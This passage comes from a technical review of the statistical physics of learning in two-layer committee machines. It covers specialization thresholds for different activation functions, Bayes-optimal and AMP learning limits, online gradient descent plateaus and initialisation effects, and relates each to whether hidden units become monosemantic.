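Oostwal and colleagues found both states in their four-unit simulations with ReLU units, again starting students with a slight bias. They used 4,800 examples for 200 weights (α̃ = 24) and 20 runs for each bias. Students biased towards R > S ended with a few large positive overlaps, while those biased towards R < S kept a considerable fraction of negative ones. The two groups had similar errors over the whole range of α̃, whereas the errors of the competing sigmoidal states differed clearly. These four-unit runs support the existence of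 the reversed state, but they can't show the one-to-one reversed matching that the theory predicts for large K.

### Lower temperatures

Results in the high-temperature limit don't show whether the transition stays continuous when training fits the data closely. Afanah and Rosenow answered this question with the replica method, for a number of units K that is large but much smaller than N.

Like Ahr and colleagues for sigmoidal units, they describe the student by Δ and by δ, the corresponding quantity between two copies of the student trained on the same examples. The conditions for equilibrium fix all the remaining overlaps in terms of these two. Near the transition, the free energy is

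f = const − c₁δ² + c₂Δ² − c₃Δ⁴ + Δ²δ,

with

c₁ = 1/2 − (αβ̃²/(8π)) · (1/2 − 1/π),  c₂ = 1 − αβ̃/(2π),  c₃ = αβ̃/(24π),

and β̃ = β / [1 + β(1/4 − 1/(2π))].

The minus sign in front of δ² is normal in replica calculations, where the equilibrium value of δ is a maximum of f and not a minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = Δ²/(2c₁). Inserting this leaves

f = const + c₂Δ² + [1/(4c₁) − c₃] · Δ⁴.

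The bracket is positive at the transition, so the sign of c₂ decides everything, just as in the high-temperature calculation. It changes at

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

At high temperature the first term dominates and αβ = 2π, which agrees with Oostwal and colleagues. At zero temperature α_c falls to about 0.57, so specialization can begin with fewer examples than weights. For sigmoidal units at zero temperature, Ahr and colleagues found that the best state changes only at α = 1.

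The derivative with respect to Δ gives the size of the specialization. The paper's equation (27b) seems to contain a misprint here. Its first term reads 2c₂δ but should be 2c₂Δ, and only the corrected version leads to the paper's next result,

Δ² = 2c₁c₂ / (4c₁c₃ − 1).

Take β = 5 as an example. Then β̃ ≈ 3.44 and α_c ≈ 1.26 + 0.57 = 1.83. At the transition c₁ ≈ 0.344 and c₃ = 1/12, and just above it c₂ ≈ −0.547 · (α − α_c). Together these give

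Δ² ≈ 0.425 · (α − α_c).

Below 1.83 examples per weight, the error stays at the plateau value of 0.091, which depends on neither α nor β. At α = 2, the formula gives Δ ≈ 0.27. Each teacher unit then accounts for about 7% of the variation in its student unit's potential, and the error has only fallen to about 0.085. The expansion becomes inaccurate much further from the transition. For large α, 1 − Δ approaches 2/(αβ) and the error approaches 1/(2αβ), the same law as for sigmoidal units.

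The square-root growth of Δ holds at any finite β, but in the zero-temperature limit Δ grows linearly at first. The equations for Δ and δ then have the solution δ = Δ, with Δ ≈ (α − α_c)/α_c just above α_c. This equality is expected because noiseless training in effect picks a student at random from all those that fit the data, and the teacher is one of them. A student therefore resembles the teacher exactly as much as it resembles another student. On this solution, Δ reaches 0.5 at α ≈ 0.85.

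These results assume that every pair of copies is related in the same way and that all hidden units behave alike. Afanah and Rosenow checked the curvature of the free energy only for changes in Δ and δ, and they state that the stability of the replica-symmetric solution remains open. A simpler calculation gives the same value at the high-temperature end of the formula, but the rest depends on these assumptions. Their theory also doesn't cover training runs that stop short of equilibrium, or units that specialize one after another.

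### Students as wide as the input

When K reaches N, the usual description fails because there are more overlaps than weights. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025), again working at high temperature, replaces the individual overlaps with three sums. The important one, r̃, is the sum of a student unit's squared overlaps with all the teacher units, averaged over the student units. The paper also expands the error only to second order in the student–teacher overlaps.

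With N = 10¹² and a teacher of a million units, students with half as many units as the teacher, equally many, twice as many, and at least N all had a plateau followed by a continuous transition near α̃ = 2π. Wider students had a lower plateau, but it stopped getting lower once the number of student units K reached N. The threshold per weight is the same for all widths, so a student with ten times as many units needs ten times as many examples to reach the transition.

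I don't think this shows that the individual units of very wide students become monosemantic. r̃ is the share of a unit's potential that comes from all the teacher units together, so a unit that copies one teacher unit can have the same r̃ as a unit that mixes a thousand. On this evidence, the change at 2π is that the student's weights start to move into the space spanned by the teacher's.

The problem is clearest when K = M = N, because the teacher's vectors then span the whole input space and even random student vectors have r̃ = 1. Afanah and Rosenow find no transition in this case, only a constant error of 1/4 − 3/(4π) ≈ 0.011, and they interpret the student as effectively random. This error is exactly the contribution of the quartic and higher parts of the ReLU function, which distinguish aligned units from mixed ones. The expansion leaves these parts out, so in this theory even a specialized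 student never gets below 0.011. Afanah and Rosenow also report that the error decreases smoothly without a transition whenever M/N is finite, but for the same reason this doesn't rule out that units align with more data.

### Why the shape of the activation matters

The Hermite expansion turns the comparison between sigmoidal and ReLU units into a general rule. For many units and any activation function, the free energy per weight at high temperature is

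½ · (1 − α̃μ₂²) · Δ² − (α̃μ₃²/6) · Δ³ + (1/4 − α̃μ₄²/24) · Δ⁴ + …

The linear coefficient μ₁ is absent because the student has already learned the linear part.

A sigmoidal function like erf is odd, so μ₂ = 0 and specialization must come from the Δ³ term, which makes the transition discontinuous. ReLU can be written as x/2 + |x|/2, a linear function plus an even one, so μ₂ is large and μ₃ is exactly zero. The mixed state becomes unstable at α̃ = 1/μ₂² = 2π, and there is no Δ³ term to create another valley at smaller α̃. If a function has both a quadratic and a cubic part, the Δ³ term dominates near the point where the Δ² term vanishes, which makes the transition discontinuous again. A purely linear function has no transition.

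Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023), in *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis*, provide a good test of this rule. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, equal to (x/2) · [1 + erf(γx/√2)], where γ sets how sharply it bends. Like ReLU, it is a linear function plus an even one, and they found a continuous transition for every γ > 0. The threshold is about 5.58 for γ = 1, is lowest at γ = √2, and tends to 2π as GELU approaches ReLU. As γ goes to zero, GELU becomes linear and the threshold goes to infinity. GELU is not convex, so the result also rules out convexity as the explanation for ReLU's continuous transition.

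They then mixed GELU with erf and found that any nonzero share of erf makes the transition discontinuous. This classification is correct, and their formula for the effect matches the expansion above. But for γ = 1 and 10% erf, the expansion gives a jump in Δ of only about 0.002, too small to distinguish from a continuous transition in a network of realistic size. The jump is about 0.16 with equal shares and 0.76 with pure erf. In practice, the size of the cubic part relative to the quadratic part matters more than whether the cubic part is exactly zero.

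The dependence on the activation function's shape seems to carry over to other settings. *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2024) uses the Hermite expansion to extend the analysis to arbitrary activation functions, for training in which every example is new. For networks whose width is comparable to the input dimension, *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) compares three activation functions and finds no transition for one, a continuous transition for another and a sharp transition for the third.

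The quadratic part sets the threshold, but it cannot tie a unit to a single feature, because rotating the weight vectors among themselves leaves it unchanged. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, whose theory covers generic activation functions, find a "specialization" solution with R > S even when the activation is x². That aligned student is one of infinitely many equally good ones, and nearly all the others have mixed units. In a ReLU network, the quartic and higher parts favor the aligned student, but they lower the error by at most 0.011, about an eighth of the plateau. Becoming monosemantic therefore reduces a ReLU network's error much less than leaving the mixed state does.

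## Threshold units and the best possible learner

A sigmoidal or ReLU student can stay mixed because the examples contain too little information to tell the teacher's units apart, or because training fails to use that information when it is present. Separating these causes requires knowing what an ideal learner would do with the same data. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) worked this out for the hard committee machine, the oldest version of the model, in which each unit outputs plus or minus one and the majority vote is the output. Physicists had worked out this model's main states in the early 1990s.

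### Tree and fully connected committees

Schwarze and Hertz, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, studied students with many hidden units, but far fewer than inputs. In the tree version, each hidden unit reads its own block of N/K inputs, and teacher and student have the same wiring. The machine has N weights in total, so P examples give P/N examples per weight. Exchanging two student units would change the output, because they read different inputs. The wiring therefore fixes which student unit corresponds to which teacher unit, and no student unit can become a mixture of teacher units.

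With continuous weights, the tree's error decreases smoothly at every temperature. Without noise it approaches 1.25/α for large α, twice the error of a perceptron (a single threshold unit). With weights restricted to plus or minus one, the tree jumps from poor to perfect generalization. At β = 1 the perfect state becomes the best one at α ≈ 1.98, and the poor state persists until α ≈ 3.56. Schwarze and Hertz checked this by simulating nine hidden units and 75 inputs, slowly enlarging the training set and then shrinking it. The error followed different paths in the two directions, as expected when two states coexist.

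In the fully connected version, every hidden unit reads all the inputs, and the permutation symmetry returns. Schwarze and Hertz solved it in the annealed approximation, which replaces the average of the logarithm of the partition function (the sum over all weight settings) by the logarithm of its average. This is exact at high temperature, and experience with other learnable rules suggested that it gives the right shape of the learning curve at lower temperatures too. With little data, all student units overlap equally with all teacher units, and the error levels off near

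(1/π) · arccos √(2/π) ≈ 0.206.

With more data, a specialized state appears with Δ close to 1. With still more, it becomes the best state, and the error drops abruptly. The mixed state remains metastable for any larger α, as in large sigmoidal machines. With binary weights, the plateau is the same, but the new state is a perfect copy of the teacher.

### Why the mixed committee is a linear classifier

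The plateau has the value it does because, for large K, the student gives the same answers as a perceptron that points along the sum of the teacher's vectors. Let z be the sum of the teacher units' potentials divided by √K, which is a projection of the input onto that direction. In the mixed state each overlap is of order K^(−3/4), so z contributes only about K^(−1/4) to a student unit's potential, and the rest is unrelated to the teacher. Each unit's vote is therefore only very weakly correlated with z. But the K units' small biases toward the sign of z add up to about K^(3/4), while the random parts of their votes add up to only about √K, so for large K the majority vote is the sign of z.

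The teacher's vote total has a correlation of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 with z. Two Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which gives the plateau of 0.206. No other direction correlates more strongly with the teacher's vote, so the mixed committee does exactly as well as the best perceptron. Gabrié and colleagues make the more general point that committee machines behave like linear models when data are scarce.

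A committee of linear units never specializes, however much data it has. Aubin and colleagues confirm this in their formalism, where the best overlaps of such a committee are always all equal.

The parity machine, whose output is the product of its units' signs, lacks a linear part. For K = 2, Aubin and colleagues find that its overlaps are exactly zero below the specialization threshold, so the learner does no better than guessing until it can tell the two units apart. With Gaussian weights, the threshold is about 1.24 examples per weight.

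### The Bayes-optimal setting

Aubin and colleagues replace the trained student with a learner that knows the teacher's architecture and the probability distribution, or prior, from which the teacher's weights were drawn, but not the weights themselves. It computes the posterior, the probability of each possible teacher given the examples, and averages over it to predict a new label. No other procedure has a lower expected squared error. If this learner cannot tell the teacher's units apart, no learner can do so from the same examples.

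A K×K overlap matrix q describes the learner's state. Its entry (k, l) is the average, over the N inputs, of the teacher's weight into unit k times the learner's estimate of the weight into unit l. For a student drawn at random from the posterior, the diagonal entries are R and the off-diagonal entries are S.

The posterior gives equal probability to all K! orderings of the teacher's units, so averaging over the whole posterior would mix the units together even with unlimited data. The claim that the learner's overlaps converge to the predicted q is therefore rigorous only if the learner also receives some side information, however weak.

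The matrix q follows from a function of two K×K matrices,

f(q, r) = ψ(r) + (P/N) · Ψ(q) − ½ · Tr(rq),

evaluated where it is smallest over q and then largest over r. Each of the first two terms belongs to a small estimation problem with only K unknowns. ψ describes how well one can guess the K weights attached to a single input from noisy observations of strength r. Ψ describes how much a label reveals about the K potentials of an example when the learner already knows the part of them described by q. The matrices q and r have to be consistent with each other, since better knowledge of the weights makes each label more informative, and more informative labels improve the estimates of the weights.

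Physicists had obtained this formula with the replica method, and Aubin and colleagues prove it for a fixed number of hidden units as N and P grow in proportion. Their theorem assumes a prior with bounded support, a bounded and smooth activation, independent Gaussian inputs and a little noise on the labels, but they explain how to extend it to Gaussian weights, sign units and noiseless labels. The proof gradually transforms the network into the two small problems, and it requires that certain perturbations not shrink in volume along the way. Aubin and colleagues guarantee this by assuming, without proof, that a particular sum of derivatives is never negative. This assumption qualifies Gabrié and colleagues' description of the specialization transition as rigorously derived.

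The theorem does not establish the thresholds directly. For K = 2, they come from solving the formula numerically; for large K, from an expansion that takes N to infinity first and assumes that all hidden units play the same role.

### Approximate message passing

Computing the posterior directly takes a time that grows exponentially with N. Approximate message passing (AMP) is a fast iterative method that estimates the average of the posterior. For each input it stores K estimated weights and their uncertainty, and it repeats four steps:

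1. For every example, predict the K potentials from the current weights, with an uncertainty. A correction term removes the influence that the example itself had on those weights in the previous round.
2. Compare the prediction with the label and compute how the potentials should shift to agree with it.
3. For every input, add up the shifts from all examples. The result acts like a noisy measurement of the K weights attached to that input.
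4. Combine this measurement with the prior to obtain new weights and uncertainties.

For large N, a short recursion called state evolution predicts the overlap matrix after each round:

r = 2(P/N) · ∇Ψ(q),  then  new q = 2 · ∇ψ(r).

The fixed points of the recursion are exactly the stationary points of f, so the ideal learner and AMP have the same possible states. The ideal learner is in the best of these states, while AMP ends in whichever one the recursion reaches from its starting point.

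### The thresholds

Aubin and colleagues count examples per input dimension for K = 2, so the values below are half of theirs.

| Machine | Weights | Event | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | Gaussian | The ideal learner and AMP both start to specialize | 1.02 |
| K = 2 | Binary | A perfect copy of the teacher becomes the best state | 0.77 |
| K = 2 | Binary | AMP starts to specialize | 0.79 |
| K = 2 | Binary | AMP reaches the perfect copy | 1.00 |
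| Large K | Gaussian | A specialized state appears | 7.17 |
| Large K | Gaussian | The specialized state becomes the best one | 7.65 |

With two units and Gaussian weights, specialization is continuous, and the error falls quickly once specialization starts. AMP does as well as the ideal learner throughout. Runs with N = 10,000, averaged over ten data sets, agree closely with the prediction. Below 1.02 examples per weight, even the ideal learner mixes the units, so in this case a mixed unit means there is too little data.

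Binary weights change this even for K = 2. The ideal learner jumps from the mixed state to a perfect copy of the teacher at α ≈ 0.77. AMP does not change at that point. It begins to specialize gradually at a slightly larger α and jumps to zero error only at α ≈ 1. Between α ≈ 0.77 and α ≈ 1, the examples determine the teacher completely, but AMP recovers it only partly. The gap is wider for the two-unit parity machine with binary weights, from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight.

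For large K and Gaussian weights the transition is discontinuous. The ideal learner's error stays at about 0.28 until α ≈ 7.65. Solving the equations of Aubin and colleagues at that point gives Δ ≈ 0.93 and an error of about 0.20 in the specialized state, so a single teacher unit accounts for about 87% of the variation in a student unit's potential. After specialization, the error falls as 1.25/α for large α, the same law as for the tree committee, whose wiring determines in advance which student unit matches which teacher unit.

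The plateau of 0.28 is consistent with the earlier value of 0.206 because the two measure different errors. The 0.28 that Aubin and colleagues report is half the mean squared difference between the true label and the averaged prediction, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. This equals the fraction of inputs that a student drawn at random from the posterior mislabels. If the ideal learner answers with the sign of its average, it is wrong on 20.6% of inputs in the mixed state, the same as the best perceptron.

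### The gap between data and algorithm

Above α ≈ 7.65, the specialized state is the best one, but AMP does not reach it because a small Δ shrinks near the mixed state, where one round turns it into about 0.36 · α · Δ². At α = 10, a Δ of 0.05 becomes 0.009 after one round and 0.0003 after the next. Only a learner that starts with Δ above about 0.4 moves towards the specialized state, and a random start in a large network gives a Δ close to zero.

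As in large sigmoidal machines, the mixed state persists because the activation function, here the sign function, is odd and has no quadratic part. ReLU has a quadratic part, which makes the mixed state unstable at least at high temperature, so there is no reason to expect this kind of gap for ReLU units.

The gap for sign units grows with K. Aubin and colleagues show that the mixed state remains stable for AMP as long as P is much smaller than NK², so α has to reach at least the order of K before AMP can specialize. With N = 1,000 and K = 100, the specialized state is the best one from about 765,000 examples, but AMP stays mixed until around ten million or more. They did not calculate where, or whether, the mixed state becomes unstable at that scale. The result for large K comes from state evolution, not from runs of the algorithm, which becomes slow for K > 2 because each step involves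 K-dimensional integrals.

Aubin and colleagues call their result strong evidence of hardness, relying on a widely held conjecture that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in N beats AMP on such problems. AMP's failure does not prove that every efficient algorithm fails. They expect the hard region to motivate better algorithms, as such regions have in other problems. They also conjecture that a student with more hidden units than the teacher would not improve on AMP's error here.

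Aubin and colleagues do not apply this gap to monosemantic units, but if we do, it means that mixed units are weak evidence about the data. When α is between about 7.65 and the order of K, almost every teacher consistent with the examples has nearly the same separate units, yet a learner that starts with no information about the teacher ends with every unit mixed and an error no better than a linear model's. More data would eventually help, as would a good initial guess at the right alignment. The delay that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues saw in gradient descent with sigmoidal units is a milder version of this gap.

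Below 7.65, the mixed state is the best use of the available examples, and a student that matched each of its units to one teacher unit would predict worse on average. Mixed units are therefore not always a failure of training.

### Which directions an efficient learner can find

Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, extend the analysis from committees to any function that depends on the input through a fixed number of projections. AMP is only believed to be the best of all polynomial-time algorithms, but they cite proofs that it is the best of all first-order iterative methods, a class that includes gradient descent. So for sign units the gap also applies to ordinary training, at least when training starts without information about the teacher.

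Troiani and colleagues classify the directions in the space of the teacher's vectors by how much data AMP needs to find them. AMP finds trivial directions in a single step at any α > 0. It finds easy directions only when α is above a critical value, and it can't find hard directions, such as those in the parity of three or more signs, at any finite α. Finding one direction can also make others easier to find. In the function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the second term becomes linear in z₂ once the learner knows z₁, and the third becomes linear in z₃ once it also knows z₂. Troiani and colleagues find that AMP can learn directions in sequence like this, in what is called a staircase, for a considerably larger class of functions than gradient descent that uses each example once.

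In a hard committee with a majority vote, the sum of the teacher's vectors is a trivial direction. A positive label raises the expected potential of every teacher unit by the same amount, so the first step of AMP already points along the sum. The other K − 1 directions are the differences between teacher units, which a learner needs in order to specialize. Knowing the sum makes labels more informative about these differences, but for large K, according to the thresholds of Aubin and colleagues, this help is too weak until α is at least of order K.

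Troiani and colleagues study when a learner finds some part of the space spanned by the teacher's vectors, in any basis. Specialization requires more, because units in that space can still be mixtures of the teacher's vectors. A threshold for finding the space is therefore at most a lower bound on the data needed for monosemantic units.

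## Gradient descent on fresh examples: the plateau before units specialize

The equilibrium and Bayes-optimal theories give the amount of data at which units can specialize, but they don't describe how the units change during ordinary gradient descent. In the mid-1990s physicists found that they could calculate these changes exactly for large N if the student used each example for only one update. Biehl and Schwarze proposed this approach, and Saad and Solla (1995), in *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines*, applied it to committee machines with K student units and M teacher units. Since every example is new, the student can't overfit, and its weights are always independent of the next input.

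### Equations for the overlaps

After each input x, the student moves its weight vectors down the gradient of the squared error on that input:

w_i → w_i + (η/√N) · e · g′(h_i) · x,  with e = [g(u_1) + … + g(u_M)] − [g(h_1) + … + g(h_K)].

Here η is the learning rate, g′ is the slope of the activation function, and e is the teacher's output minus the student's. (This literature leaves out the factor 1/√K in the output.) The student's vectors can now change length, so the theory tracks the unnormalized products

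R_im = w_i · v_m / N  and  Q_ij = w_i · w_j / N.

Q_ii is the squared length of a student vector in units of the teacher's, and R_im/√Q_ii is the overlap in the earlier sense.

Taking the dot product of the update with v_m shows that one example changes R_im by (η/N) · e · g′(h_i) · u_m. Each change is tiny and partly random. For large N, however, the student sees a huge number of examples before R and Q change noticeably, so the random parts average out. With t = P/N, the number of examples per input dimension, the result is an ordinary differential equation:

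dR_im/dt = η · ⟨e · g′(h_i) · u_m⟩ = η · [ Σ_n ⟨g′(h_i) u_m g(u_n)⟩ − Σ_j ⟨g′(h_i) u_m g(h_j)⟩ ].

The angle brackets denote averages over inputs. The factor e stops all learning once the student's output is correct. The factor g′(h_i) means that a unit learns mostly from inputs on which its activation function is steep. The factor u_m selects the part of the change along v_m. In the second form, the first sum pulls student unit i towards the teacher's vectors, and the second sum subtracts what the student's units already contribute, including unit i itself. The two sums nearly cancel on the plateau.

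The equation for the student's own products has an extra term:

dQ_ij/dt = η · ⟨e · [g′(h_i) h_j + g′(h_j) h_i]⟩ + η² · ⟨e² · g′(h_i) g′(h_j)⟩.

The η² term comes from the squared length of the update. Each update has a random component that lengthens the student's vectors, but this effect is negligible at a small learning rate.

Like the error, these averages depend only on the R's, the Q's and the fixed teacher, so the system of equations is closed. For the sigmoidal activation erf(x/√2), the averages in dR_im/dt have the closed form

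⟨g′(a) · b · g(c)⟩ = (2/π) · [V_bc (1 + V_aa) − V_ab V_ac] / [ (1 + V_aa) · √((1 + V_aa)(1 + V_cc) − V_ac²) ],

where V_ab is the average of a · b. As Saad and Solla point out in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, the description becomes exact as N grows.

### A run with two units

In a network with K = M = 2, perpendicular teacher vectors, sigmoidal units and a small learning rate, the student starts from random weights with Q_11 = Q_22 = 1, and with Q_12 and the student–teacher overlaps close to zero. The error, divided by K as in the earlier sections, is initially 1/3.

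At the start, the formula gives dR_im/dt = η/π for every pair of units. Both student units therefore move towards both teacher units at the same speed, and the error falls fast because the student is learning the linear part of the teacher.

The fast phase ends near a symmetric fixed point, which Inoue, Park and Okada calculate in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*. At this point, if the teacher vectors are perpendicular, both student vectors equal (v_1 + v_2)/√6. Each has squared length 1/3 and a normalized overlap of 0.71 with each teacher unit, so each teacher unit accounts for half of the variance in a student unit's potential. The error is 0.0058, less than 2% of its initial value.

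If teacher units stand for features, these two student units are as polysemantic as possible, and they are also identical. At equilibrium, entropy kept the two mixed units nearly perpendicular. Gradient descent at a small learning rate has no such entropic force, and the parts of the student's vectors outside the teacher's plane decay.

Two identical units have the same potential and the same slope, so they receive the same update and stay identical. The fixed point is a saddle. The error rises in most directions away from it but falls in the direction that turns one student vector towards v_1 and the other towards v_2. Let φ be the angle between the student's vectors and κ the angle between the teacher's. For small φ, Inoue and colleagues find

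dφ/dt = c · sin²κ · φ.

For perpendicular teacher vectors, c ≈ 0.066η, so a small difference between the units grows exponentially, but slowly. For a long time the error hardly changes while φ increases from, say, 0.001 to 0.01, because neither angle is large enough to affect the output noticeably. When φ becomes large, the error drops and each student unit's vector reaches that of one teacher unit.

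Kinzel describes the same sequence for K = M = 3, where the theory has 15 variables, nine R's and six Q's. The symmetric fixed point attracts strongly in almost all directions and repels weakly in one or a few. At η = 1 the equations have at least ten fixed points. Changing the learning rate can create, split or remove some of them, and the behavior is simplest at small learning rates.

In large sigmoidal machines at equilibrium, the mixed state is a local optimum that the student may never leave. In the two-unit run above, it is only a saddle, so the student always leaves eventually, and what matters is how long that takes.

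### How long the plateau lasts

Solving the equation for φ gives the time in which the angle grows from φ_0 to φ_1:

t = ln(φ_1/φ_0) / (c · sin²κ).

For perpendicular teacher vectors, this is about 15/η times the logarithm of the growth factor. Growth by a factor of 100 takes t ≈ 70/η, and growth by a factor of 10,000 takes t ≈ 140/η. The plateau's length is proportional to the logarithm of the inverse of the initial asymmetry, so a much smaller asymmetry makes it only moderately longer. Zhou and colleagues write that the length diverges with "the inverse of the logarithm" of the initial asymmetry, but they evidently mean the logarithm of the inverse, because their wording would make the plateau shorter for more symmetric students.

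The formula holds only close to the saddle, and the fast phase also changes the asymmetry before the student reaches it. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) therefore multiplies the escape time by a constant that depends on how much the weights vary at the start and on the plateau. It determines the constant from numerical solutions.

With random initial weights, the overlaps differ from zero by about 1/√N, so the logarithm is roughly ½ ln N. The number of examples seen during the plateau then grows as N ln N, slightly faster than the number of weights. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, solved the equations for 100 random starts each at N = 10⁵ and N = 10⁷ and found a slightly longer plateau at the larger size, consistent with the logarithmic dependence.

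They also point out that in the limit of infinite N, the random start becomes exactly symmetric, and the solution of the equations then never breaks the symmetry. A finite network with random initial weights still breaks the symmetry, because the random choice of examples also creates small differences between its units. But if two of its units start with exactly the same weights, they stay identical.

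### What lengthens or removes the plateau

The factor sin²κ makes the plateau longer when the teacher's units are similar. According to the formula, escape is about 2.4 times slower when the teacher's vectors have an overlap of 0.75 than when they are perpendicular, and about 11 times slower at 0.95. Inoue and colleagues measured plateau lengths that grew as about κ⁻³, which is steeper than the κ⁻² that the formula alone gives for small angles. They expect similar teacher vectors to force the student closer to the saddle as well, which may account for part of the difference. They also trained networks with N = 1,000 from random weights, and these followed the predicted curves closely. If teacher units stand for features, a student separates dissimilar features early and may represent similar ones with shared units for much longer.

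Changing the training method can remove the plateau. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change of the weights alters the network's output. Near the saddle, moving the two student vectors apart hardly alters the output, so the matrix is almost zero in that direction and its inverse is very large. This enlarges exactly the step that ordinary gradient descent takes too slowly. The equation for the angle becomes

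dφ/dt = 2η · tan²(κ/2) / φ.

Now the speed increases as the units become more alike. The solution, φ² = φ_0² + 4η · tan²(κ/2) · t, contains no logarithm, and the escape time stays finite even when φ_0 goes to zero. In the runs of Inoue and colleagues, the plateau almost disappeared for every teacher they tried, as long as the learning rate was small compared with the initial overlap. But the method requires knowing the input distribution and inverting a large matrix, and it becomes unstable where the two units coincide. Inoue and colleagues used a formula for the inverse that is valid for Gaussian inputs.

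Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, replaced the factor η · e · g′(h_i) in the gradient descent update with an arbitrary function and chose the function that reduces the generalization error fastest at each example. In simulations with N = 5,000 and K = M = 2, the plateau was much shorter than with ordinary gradient descent. The optimized rule lengthens the student's vectors and makes them point away from each other, which amplifies small differences between the units.

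Early in training, according to Vicente and Caticha, the fastest way to reduce the error is to use the two units as one unit with a doubled output. A greedy student that always did this would never leave the plateau, because it would suppress the differences between its units that it needs later. Their rule escapes only because it optimizes among students whose units already differ. It also relies on quantities that a real student doesn't have, such as its overlaps with the teacher, so it serves mainly as a benchmark.

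Even with ordinary gradient descent, the inputs affect the plateau. Yoshida and Okada observed that plateaus are well known in theory but rarely seen in practice. A small ReLU network showed them when it learned IRIS, a classic data set of flower measurements, but a larger one showed none when it learned MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. To find out why, they extended the equations to inputs whose components are correlated and have different variances. The update of R_im then involves the input covariance matrix Σ, so the overlaps are no longer enough. The theory also needs the products w_i · Σ v_m, w_i · Σ² v_m and so on, up to the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ.

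Solving these equations for two sigmoidal units, Yoshida and Okada found that two properties of the inputs matter:

- Their overall scale. Inputs with a smaller variance make the plateau longer but also lower, and its length increases faster than in inverse proportion to the variance.
- The spread of the eigenvalues. With the average variance fixed, a broader spread makes the plateau shorter.

The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for IRIS and 0.112 for MNIST. Yoshida and Okada therefore suggest that a network learning MNIST may be on a plateau that is very long but too low to notice. On such a plateau, the network's error would make it look fully trained while its units were still mixtures. The theory behind this suggestion covers networks with two hidden units and a single output, and Yoshida and Okada did not measure the alignment of units in the MNIST network.

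### Starting weights that decide the outcome

In these committee machines, the starting weights affect how long the plateau lasts but not the final alignment. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the starting weights can also affect the outcome when the student trains its output weights. Earlier work had concluded that sigmoidal students specialize and ReLU students don't. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that produced the opposite result, with a ReLU student that had a few strong overlaps and a sigmoidal student whose units shared the teacher's units redundantly.

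They call a student specialized if one unit accounts for a feature entirely while the others stay inactive, which differs from the criterion Δ > 0. Two units that copy the same teacher unit are not specialized by this definition, although each responds to a single feature.

To see what the starting weights do, they first studied a network without activation functions, with two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit has an output weight a and a vector of input weights that, after an early phase of alignment, one number b describes. The unit contributes ω = a · b to the output. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, with the same factor, so the quantity

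λ = a² − b²

stays constant throughout training. Jarvis and colleagues call it the weight imbalance. For a single unit and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the contribution follows

dω/dt ∝ √(λ² + 4ω²) · (s − ω),

where s is the strength of the input–output relation that the network has to learn. A balanced unit (λ = 0) starts at a speed proportional to its own small contribution and grows exponentially from almost nothing, much as the angle φ does near the saddle. An imbalanced unit starts at full speed, because the square root is then about |λ| even when ω = 0.

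When one of two hidden units has a much larger imbalance, it learns the whole relation before the other has begun, leaving no error for the slower unit to learn from. If the imbalances are similar, both units learn part of the relation. Jarvis and colleagues computed how close the slower unit comes to starting to learn for many pairs of imbalances, considering only units whose output weight is larger than their input weights. They found a clear boundary between specialized and shared solutions. The theory explains how one unit can keep another from learning, but it cannot explain why units align with separate teacher units, since nothing about linear units favors one teacher unit over another.

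Their second experiment uses the differential equations for nonlinear students, with additional equations for the output weights. The teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. They write the student's starting output weights as (r cos θ, r sin θ). At θ = 0, only one unit has a nonzero output weight, and at θ = π/4 the two weights are equal. They tried five values of θ between these extremes, values of r up to 1, and standard deviations of the input weights from 0.001 to 1.

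To measure the result, they used the entropy of the trained weights,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,  with p_i = |a_i| / Σ_j |a_j|,

along with a similar entropy for the squared lengths Q_ii and a third measure that combines the two. With two units, H is 0 if one unit does everything and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they share equally. Output weights in the ratio 9 to 1 give 0.33. The asymmetry θ had the strongest effect on the combined measure, for both ReLU and sigmoidal units, and the overall scale of the weights also mattered. The more unequal the output weights at the start, the more specialized the trained student. (The paper's abstract claims that high weight entropy favors specialization, which contradicts its own definition, where maximum entropy means no specialization.)

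Jarvis and colleagues also tested imbalance on networks closer to practice. They trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, on pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes. They scaled the initial weights of the early encoder layers by a gain g between 0.3 and 3, and those of the last layer by 1/g. Smaller gains, which make the last layer's weights relatively large, gave more "disentangled" codes, in which each number tends to track one property of the scene, with about the same reconstruction error. This is the part of their evidence closest to monosemantic units, though it covers one data set and four random seeds per setting.

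They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity using many more units, on a 16-unit layer of a network that had learned MNIST. In ten runs without any penalty on activity, larger initial output weights made the autoencoder's 2,048 units active on far fewer images. With the usual sparsity penalty, the starting imbalance had no effect, so an explicit penalty can apparently override the starting weights. The test measured only activity, and units that are active on fewer images aren't necessarily tied to one feature.

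### Forgetting an earlier task

Two students with the same low error can still behave differently when they learn something new. Jarvis and colleagues trained a student on one teacher and then on a second whose weights mix the first teacher's weights with fresh random ones. The similarity γ runs from 0 for unrelated teachers to 1 for teachers with the same input weights. The student uses the same hidden units for both tasks but separate output weights for each. Forgetting is the increase in its error on the first task.

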